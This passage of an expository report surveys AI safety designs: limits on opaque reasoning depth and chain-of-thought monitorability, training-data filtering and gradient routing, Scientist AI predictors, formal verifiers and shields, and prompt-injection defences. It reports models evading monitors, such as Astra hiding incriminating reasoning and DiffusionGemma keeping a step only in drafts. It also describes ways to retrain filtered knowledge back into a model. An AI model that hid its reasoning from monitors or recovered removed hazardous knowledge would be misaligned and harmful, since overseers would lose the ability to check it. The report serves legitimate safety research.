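3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the output as a different kind of data, for example by training it to use ordinary words as a code for its activations.

They add that training must not send error signals back through the output as if it were a continuous quantity. Such signals could turn the output into whatever helps the next layer, regardless of what it means to a reader.

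A developer can check all of this before training begins by examining the architecture, the training recipe and the deployment plan. The deployment plan matters because the same model can have different depths in different systems. Text summaries, text memories and text messages between agents add no depth. A model that takes 1,000 latent steps, however, has 1,000 times the depth of a single pass, and if agents exchange activations, the longest chain of these exchanges determines the depth.

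Sheffield and colleagues work through one small model, Gemma3-1B. It has 26 layers, and in 22 of them each token can look back at only the last 512 tokens. In each of these layers, attention contributes a depth of 45 and the rest of the layer 28, which makes 73. In the other four layers, tokens can look back over the full 32,768. One of the sums then has 64 times as many terms, which adds log₂ 64 = 6 and makes 79. Producing the output token adds another 32. The total is

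22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model was 4,490. The figures differ because Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several. Two depths are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

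For a standard transformer, the new measure is roughly *L* × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17), with each logarithm rounded up. Depth therefore depends mainly on the number of layers, *L*, which has grown slowly. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and past patterns hold, depth would grow by about 22% a year. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

The measure gives some odd results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high largely because of a repetitive normalisation procedure, which adds 12,200 to its depth but handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They also point out that depth doesn't distinguish one deeply recurrent model from a swarm of them sharing unreadable messages, although the swarm could do far more work that nobody can read.

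A more serious limitation is that written reasoning still counts as readable even if it turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning, because its status is decided before training. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring legible text but decided against it, because a developer could not know before training whether the model would comply. The requirement would also tempt developers to train the model to write clean-looking text, which may reflect its actual reasoning less faithfully.

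### A model that revises its whole answer

DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing from left to right. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens, which people can read, along with an unreadable vector for each position. This vector blends all the tokens the model is considering for that position, weighted by their probabilities.

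*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the depth is at most 608,016 if the blends are unreadable and at most 23,571 if they are readable. These bounds are 28.6 and 1.1 times the 21,235 calculated for the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes in the usual order. The higher bound assumes that DiffusionGemma runs all 48 rounds, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

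The researchers tested which figure was fairer by cutting each blend down to either its eight most probable tokens or the tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it didn't need the rest of the blend. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the remaining tokens, even in the earliest rounds, matched or resembled a token that ended up at or near the same position. With the top eight, many tokens had no such explanation, and the researchers could not rule out that they carried some reasoning. In separate tests, DiffusionGemma's text was about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's.

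A reader of the final text could miss a necessary step in the model's reasoning. In one test, the researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In one run the model first wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms, and then replaced it, so the digit appears only in the drafts.

Under Sheffield and colleagues' rules, DiffusionGemma counts as deep because its training never tied the blends to anything people write or read. The resulting figure of 28.6 can be calculated without experiments, but it may count against a model whose reasoning people can follow. The figure of 1.1, by contrast, depends on experiments with one finished model. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the blends much harder to read, so a developer who relied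 on that figure would have to repeat the experiments for every successor.

### The dispute over Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the news site The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that the company had built the model with "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. Such a model runs through some of its layers several times before it chooses a token. If the whole stack runs *k* times, the depth is *k* times as large. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that looping gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model but also lets the model do more of its thinking before it writes anything.

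Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read how their models reasoned. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said investigators had worked out what happened in the Hugging Face incident largely by reading the models' chains of thought.

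OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", which he blamed on confused reporting. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper recommending that developers measure monitorability (how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing), publish the results, and weigh them before training or releasing a model.

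The critics' own measure partly supports him. A model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as one with 120 ordinary layers, so a loop is not dangerous in itself. But a doubling is still substantial, since it would take about three and a half years at 22% a year. GPT-4's design is secret, so outsiders can't quantify or check Pachocki's statement. Once a company has a working looped design, it can easily add depth by adding loops, so the worry about precedent has some force even if Astra is fairly shallow.

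In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company saw no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary text, and it stresses that the worrying results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It still concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the company has no promising backup for chain-of-thought monitoring yet.

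According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI promises in Astra's system card not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit", but does not define the limit. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models' growing intelligence rather than to changes in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but think greater depth may have contributed significantly. If Korbak is right, a cap on depth would not have prevented the decline.

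### More reasoning at the same depth

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) provided evidence that both explanations can be true. It examines how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models reason better without writing when the base model (the model after pretraining) has a lower perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

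draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence from several sources for the same link. The post urges every frontier developer to publish how the perplexity of its base models relates to the length of the tasks its models can do without written reasoning.

Any bound on depth has this problem, because depth measures the number of steps, not what a model achieves with them. A stronger model may recall an answer that a weaker one had to work out, or find a shorter route to it. If a company's pretraining loss keeps falling, each new model could need to write less than the last, even if depth stays constant.

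Outside tests suggest that the decline extends beyond one company's measurements. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. The institute tracks these properties when it tests frontier models before release.

### What the text has to contain, and who reads it

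A model with little opaque depth has to pass long reasoning through tokens, but it need not describe that reasoning honestly or completely. It might write down an intermediate result without saying what the result is for. A harmful decision that takes only a few steps might not appear in the text at all. Sheffield and colleagues hope that limiting opaque depth will help against dangers that need a lot of sequential thought, such as a plan to behave well in training to gain power later.

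Developers can separately train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about the output that follows. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, for instance because earlier training had compressed it. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from tests of particular models, and reasoning that predicts an answer well can still omit the motive behind it.

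Another check is to paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model still performs as well. If it does, its performance probably depends on the ordinary meaning of the words. Sheffield and colleagues want companies to measure this, although paraphrasing every few steps in everyday use would make a model much more expensive to run.

Somebody also has to understand the text. Frontier models write far more than people can read, so developers use other models to read much of it, and these may be weaker than the model they monitor. Reading a model's reasoning is easier than beating it at the oversight games described earlier, as long as the model writes that reasoning for its own use. The more control the model has over what it writes, the less safe that assumption is.

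Keeping depth low reduces performance, because the developer gives up the efficiency gains from loops and latent reasoning. Some of that loss is worth accepting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that a smaller model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor than a larger one of equal ability. A developer can therefore gain some readability by using a smaller model and more computing time.

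To decide how low the depth should be, a developer has to evaluate what a model can do in a single pass. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to do this. As in any capability evaluation, too little elicitation can miss capabilities the model already has, but too much fine-tuning may teach it new ones. A successor with the same design has the same calculated depth, but the developer has to re-evaluate what it can do within that depth.

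## Systems built without dangerous knowledge or without goals of their own

Limiting opaque depth restricts how far a model can reason out of sight, but not its knowledge or goals. The model can still recall the recipe for a poison in a single pass or write out a harmful plan in plain English. Developers could instead try to build a model that never learned dangerous facts, or one that has no goals of its own.

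### Filtering the training data

Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge after a model has acquired it. They pretrain the model and then teach it to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who gets hold of the weights can try to train the refusals away, and a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried removing the knowledge from the training data instead:

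1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on biology that bears on weapons and lists their key terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents pass.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the rest and rejects those it scores as hazardous.
4. The researchers train a new model from scratch on what is left.

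The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers tested their knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless topics closely related to dangerous ones. A model can score 46% on the original set by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers saw no loss on unrelated tests, such as other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

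The researchers then attacked the models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when the model was trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a customer might do with no bad intentions. The filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge after such training.

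The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, though, so a serious attacker could do more. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, and suspect that good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. The cost and expertise required would stop most amateurs but probably not a state.

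### Confining a topic to removable parameters

Data filtering depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It therefore removed about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones. The 2% it missed may matter more in larger models, which learn more from each example.

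*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that tolerates more labelling mistakes. Training normally adjusts all of a model's parameters slightly after each batch of text to reduce its errors. Gradient routing controls which parameters a given text can adjust. In Shilov and colleagues' version, the developer reserves a small share of the parameters for the dangerous topic, and text labelled hazardous adjusts only those. The reserved parameters are switched off when the model trains on clearly harmless text, so it learns to predict that text without them. Unlabelled text can adjust all the parameters. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

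Training on unlabeled hazardous text still tends to adjust mainly the reserved parameters, apparently because they already hold related knowledge. A filter would have let that text through.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. At any given level of general knowledge, their model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. Training on general knowledge was 6% slower. An attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the biology, compared with 13 million for RMU, a method that makes a finished model forget. But restoring it also took 92 million tokens after strict filtering, and 85 million after looser filtering. The method therefore improves on filtering mostly because it copes better with bad labels. The developer can also keep a copy with the reserved parameters intact for trusted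 users.

A newer method also makes retraining harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical text from the training data and then, during pretraining, repeatedly adjusted the model to predict such text worse. Retraining a one-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as it did after filtering alone. The trade-off between this resistance and the model's other knowledge also improved with model size. If that continues, stolen or published weights could become much less useful to an amateur. An attacker with enough data and compute could still retrain the model, and nobody has shown that the factor of 20 holds in a frontier model.

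### How missing facts come back

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and paired each one with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could use facts in the abstracts that they had never learned in training. Models with circuit breaking resisted this attack, and combining circuit breaking with filtering covered more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the documents.

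O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little when an attacker can find the facts with a search tool, because the attacker could have searched without the model. This seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a project that needs hundreds of scattered facts, because a good model could find them, reconcile them and explain why the last attempt failed.

A sufficiently capable model could also work out what it was never told. The attack that Mythos Preview found on the signature scheme HAWK was not in any training document, because nobody had discovered it before. A filter can remove known recipes, but removing every premise from which someone might derive a new one would also remove ordinary science. Filtering could plausibly keep a model below Anthropic's threshold for known weapons for some time, but it is much less likely to keep a model below the separate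 threshold for novel weapons.

Filtering can also be more effective in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed topic more in larger models. Those models were far too small to derive much of the missing knowledge themselves, so the result doesn't establish what would happen in frontier models.

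A developer who filters training data guarantees only that the model never trained on the documents the filter rejected. The evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability still comes from tests. These tests are better than most, because a model that still fails them after 10,000 steps of retraining probably isn't just deliberately underperforming. In an inability argument, this supports the premise that further training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.

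Leaving knowledge out of a model is most plausible when the knowledge is precise, rare and of little use to most people, such as the steps for making a particular pathogen more transmissible. Even then the boundary is hard to draw. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, and proposes putting a marker before hazardous sentences in training so that the model learns what to refuse. This preserves the benign science but gives up the guarantee that absence provides, because the hazardous knowledge is in the weights. The developer of a closed model could instead leave the hazardous facts out of the weights and give vetted researchers a database that the model can consult. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that a developer could train dual-use material back in fairly efficiently, while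 an adversary would still find it expensive.

Building models without dangerous knowledge mostly fails for hacking, because a model finds flaws with the same skills it uses to repair them. Removing published exploits would take away some shortcuts, but a model that could no longer work out how code fails would be useless to programmers. Automated AI research has the same problem.

Filtering also does little about what a model is inclined to do. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a filter can remove a precise fact because it comes from a few documents, whereas a general tendency doesn't depend on precise knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests filtering out material about honeypots and monitoring. That might make scheming harder, but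 a model could still have goals that give it a reason to scheme.

### Bounded services and the missing third property

The oldest of the three main proposals for building AI without agency came from Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argued that very capable AI could consist of many services instead of a single agent with long-term aims. Each service would do a specified job with limited resources in a limited time. A translation service, for example, would stop after translating a document. One service might design a circuit, another might test the design, and others might help people develop new services, so that together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could.

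The proposal leaves out any open-ended goal that persists from one job to the next. A system with no goal for next year gains nothing by acquiring money or avoiding shutdown this year. The proposal therefore addresses the danger of a system that seeks power for its own purposes. It does not stop people from ordering harmful services, or from combining harmless ones into a larger system that nobody has examined as a whole.

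Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different boundary in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argued that developers should not build systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, but he accepts any two of these with suitable safeguards. For example, a self-driving car acts by itself but can do only one job, and an expert adviser with broad knowledge can leave people to act on its advice. Aguirre most wants to prevent systems that could replace people in every role and escape their control. He would enforce the boundary through legal liability and caps on computing power.

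All three properties come in degrees, so regulators would have to decide how much autonomy is "high". Making a passive system autonomous may take only an afternoon of programming, whereas making a narrow system general, or a weak one intelligent, usually means training a new model. A general, intelligent, passive system is therefore much closer to the forbidden combination than a narrow one is.

Narrow systems without goals of their own already exist, but people could still misuse them. Nobody worries that Evo 2 and ESM3, which model genomes and proteins, will plot against their developers. Yet Evo 2's developers kept the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data because of the risk of misuse. Fine-tuning on the excluded genomes has since improved some of the model's dual-use abilities.

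### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep AI's generality and intelligence but remove its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that forms theories about the world and uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. Scientist AI limits the last two. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, it would return only a probability, which might be 0.05.

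Ordinary language models also began as predictors, but they predicted text. A model that learns to continue human writing learns to imitate people who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for what its answers achieve. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) change both stages of training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

First, they separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the results of running programs enter the training data as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that someone said it, and the predictor has to estimate whether it was true. If someone writes "I must not let them switch me off", the predictor learns that a person wrote this and models why, rather than learning to say it.

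Second, training never rewards a prediction for its consequences, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. A predictor trained on how its published forecasts turned out could likewise learn to make them come true. Scientist AI trains only on a fixed set of past data, so it gets no reward for manipulating the future.

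Ordinary code around the predictor decides what to release. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor's answer is 55%. Before releasing that number, the code has the predictor estimate how much seeing it, rather than getting no answer, would raise the probability of some specified harm. If the increase is too large, the code withholds the answer. This also gives the design some defence against misuse, but only while the code is in place. The same check could screen the actions of other AI systems.

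### Could a goal arise anyway?

A system can acquire an aim that nobody rewarded. Training might happen upon an "inner optimiser", a part of the network that pursues something of its own and predicts well because that keeps it in place. Bengio and colleagues respond with a bound:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is short because it only averages over the groups. The bound is useful only if *R* and *C* are small.

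Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. For example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 healthy users for the chatbot to drive them all into severe illness. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only for a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

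The share depends heavily on the errors being independent, though. A single blind spot, such as a habit of underrating slow psychological harm, could produce all 10,000 errors at once, in which case the share might be closer to 1%. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together for much the same reason. *C* is supposed to be small because no signal in training favours dangerous predictors. That is a reasonable argument against deliberate selection, but predicting well and being dangerous could still be linked by accident.

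Consequence-invariance doesn't rule out every aim either. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction influences which way it goes. A predictor that treats mirror-image outcomes alike could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, but not to 5, because it would have to push the number equally towards −5.

The definition of danger also has a gap. Bengio and colleagues measure harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so their definition leaves out hazards that the data don't reveal. They acknowledge this, and they also exclude honest mistakes, human misuse and groups of interacting predictors.

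### Wrapping the predictor in a loop

Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little. A program lists possible actions, asks the predictor how likely each one is to bring about a goal *G*, carries out the best, and repeats:

next action = the *a* that maximises *Q*(*G* | history, do *a*)

Here *Q* is the predictor's estimate, and "do *a*" means that the program takes action *a*. The predictor doesn't have to be modified to be used this way, and a better predictor makes the agent more capable.

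The goal is now visible, because a person wrote *G* into a program that others can read, and the program can use the same predictor to check for side effects before it acts. This improves on a model whose aims nobody can inspect. But a system with a badly chosen *G* can still do enormous damage, and someone with a copy of the predictor can leave out the check for side effects. The bound on dangerous predictors doesn't cover these larger systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction, so even the designers don't expect people to be content with a predictor alone.

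Customers have an economic reason to prefer agents to tools, as Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool has to wait for a person to act on each suggestion, so its owner saves time by letting it act. An agent may also be better at answering questions, because it can choose which information to seek and which calculations to run. Frontier developers now sell general models that carry out long tasks, rather than the separate services Drexler proposed. Much of these models' recent progress came from reinforcement learning on outcomes, which the Scientist AI proposal forbids for its predictor.

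LawZero maintains that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, a company that needs software written may prefer a less honest system that writes it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from the usual way of building leading models. A developer who does either gives up methods that competitors have spent years refining. A predictor probably has a better market as a monitor for other companies' agents, because it wouldn't have to replace them.

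### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026).

LawZero has published mainly theory. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for it. That step will have to label text on the scale of the internet, so it may have the same trouble with labels that data filters have. Another paper on LawZero's research page reports experiments in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations. Be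 Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other AI systems. There is no public evidence yet of how well a Scientist AI predicts, or what it would cost to train one that could keep up with a frontier model.

### Checking that a goal is absent

Consequence-invariance is a requirement on how the predictor is trained, so an auditor could verify this part of the design from the code and logs, without observing the predictor's behavior. The auditor could confirm that the training data were fixed, that nothing that happened after deployment affected training, and that the developer chose between saved versions only by how well they fitted those data. The same audit would work for a more capable successor.

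This would show only that training didn't reward a goal, not that the predictor has none. The design partly addresses this gap with a component called the Explainer, which proposes plain-language statements that bear on a question. The predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. If the predictor relied on a hidden schemer to explain its data, the schemer should appear among the statements. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that are never expressed in words, and an inner optimiser might use them.

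That leaves *R* and *C*, which nobody can calculate directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by loss, and having red teams look for dangerous ones. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many, but it could not prove the claim. Even if red teams found no dangerous predictor among 300 trained independently, the rule for clean trials means that 1% of predictors could still be dangerous, and each trial here is a complete training run. The red team would also have to recognise a dangerous predictor from its answers.

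## Checking actions against a formal specification before they take effect

A developer who can't determine a model's aims can still control which of its actions take effect. The model proposes an action, and a small trusted program, the verifier, lets it through only if it meets a specification, a precise, checkable statement of which actions or outcomes are allowed. If the check is sound and no action bypasses it, the same limits apply to an honest model, a scheming one and an untested successor.

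### A simple program behind a clever one

The idea comes from control engineering. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described what engineers now call the Simplex architecture. It switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system has the features of the first and the safety of the second (Crenshaw, 2008).

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later illustrated it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, and also have a fast one that is too complicated to verify. They can still use the fast one safely:

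1. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list, but it has no way to add, change or delete any.
2. A simple check runs through the result once and confirms that the items are in order.
3. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The output is always a correctly sorted list. Sha calls this system "provably correct for all possible new sorting components", including a person who sorts by hand. Engineers can replace the fast program without proving anything again.

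Sorting is unusually convenient because a program can check the result before anyone uses it. A flight computer often can't check whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the aircraft would still be stable after carrying out the command, which is easier. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

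According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, the paper's main finding is that reliability depends on having a simple core that works, not on how diverse the components are. The programs that Knight and Leveson tested did not fail independently, but that matters much less if a simple program can take over from any of them.

This arrangement works only if the simple program runs in time and the complicated one cannot corrupt it or the software that switches between them. The second condition is reasonable to assume for a buggy sorting program, but much less so for a model that is good at hacking.

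### A room that must stay below 30°C

Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a server room that must never get warmer than 30°C. The room is at 27°C, and the AI proposes a setting that saves energy but could warm the room by 4°C before the next decision. The verifier adds the two numbers, gets 31°C, and substitutes a safe setting such as full cooling. The check doesn't depend on the AI's reasons, so a cleverer AI has no better chance of getting the setting through. If the proposed setting would have warmed the room by only 1°C, the substitution wastes some electricity.

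This rule isn't quite enough. A setting that could add 2.5°C would pass, because 29.5°C is within the limit. But cooling equipment takes time to respond, and if the room can warm by another 1.5°C after full cooling starts, it could reach 31°C when it is too late to do anything about it. The verifier therefore has to check that the safe setting would still work after the proposed one:

current temperature + most the setting can add + most the room can warm before full cooling works ≤ 30°C

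At 27°C, this allows only settings that add up to 1.5°C.

Computers can work out such rules automatically. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call the result a shield. Their example is a controller that learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank cheaply without letting it overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100.

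An algorithm finds this rule by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the tank. The tank can do anything that the engineers' rough model permits, and the controller loses if the level ever leaves the safe range. The algorithm finds the states from which the controller can always avoid losing. The shield then blocks every action that might lead out of those states and no others, so the controller can still learn whatever saves the most energy.

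Because the shield always corrects unsafe actions, the controller may never learn to avoid them, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training. Their guarantee also depends on the rough model. If 3 litres a second could really flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room, even though the shield had worked as designed.

Google has used a less formal version of this arrangement to cool its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes neural networks that receive readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and propose settings. The local control system checks each proposal against its own limits before carrying it out, and conventional rules can take over at any time. The AI system cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average, even though the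 engineers deliberately restricted it to a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao don't report a mathematical proof that the limits are sufficient, so confidence in them depends on how well the operators who set them understood the equipment.

### World models, specifications and proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to very capable AI with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the server room example, the world model gives the most that each setting can warm the room, the specification is the 30°C limit, and the verifier adds up the numbers to check that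 the room stays within that limit.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, a causal model that experts have audited, or a model verified against the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, a standard set of tests is level 2, and automated red-teaming is level 4. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possible failures it hasn't covered. At level 9, it proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. Most of the evidence developers now offer for frontier models would be in the lower half of this scale.

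*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that only mathematical proof can guarantee control of AI more capable than people. It builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it will obey certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The paper adds provably compliant hardware, machines that meet a formal specification of their own and act only with a valid proof.

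They apply this to a group that wants to release an engineered virus. The group would need an AI to design the virus, a machine to synthesise its DNA and drones to spread it. Each of these would require a proof of safety before operating, so the group would have to get past all of them. But this would work only if someone had already defined mathematically which molecules and flights are safe.

### How a weak checker can rely on a strong prover

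In the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, a weaker overseer usually lost to a much stronger model. A proof checker can do better because it doesn't have to match the prover's ability.

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, whether a child or a superintelligence found the numbers. Formal proofs work similarly. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Finding the right steps may take a new idea, but the checker only has to confirm that each step obeys the rules, so a million-step proof takes a million small checks.

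According to Dalrymple and colleagues, humans can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. People therefore need to understand only the checker and the statement it has checked, not the proof or the AI that found it.

If a dishonest prover submits a false proof, at least one step breaks the rules and the checker rejects it. If an incompetent prover can't find a proof, the action doesn't go ahead. Either failure makes the system less useful without making it less safe. A clean test result becomes weaker evidence when a developer applies it to a more capable model, but a valid proof is just as good whoever wrote it. A better prover also gets more of the useful actions approved.

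Proof checking works only for statements that someone can write in formal language. The checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it proves the right statement, so people still have to decide what "safe" means for an action.

### Software agents that need permission

AI agents act mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund. A checker can inspect each call before it takes effect, which is particularly useful against prompt injection. Training makes agents less likely to obey planted instructions, but a checker can block the resulting call even when the agent has obeyed them.

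One approach tracks where information came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is and uses ordinary deterministic code to enforce rules about the labels. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from sending money to an account number that it read on an untrusted page. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduces a related system, CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data away from the part that decides what the agent does next.

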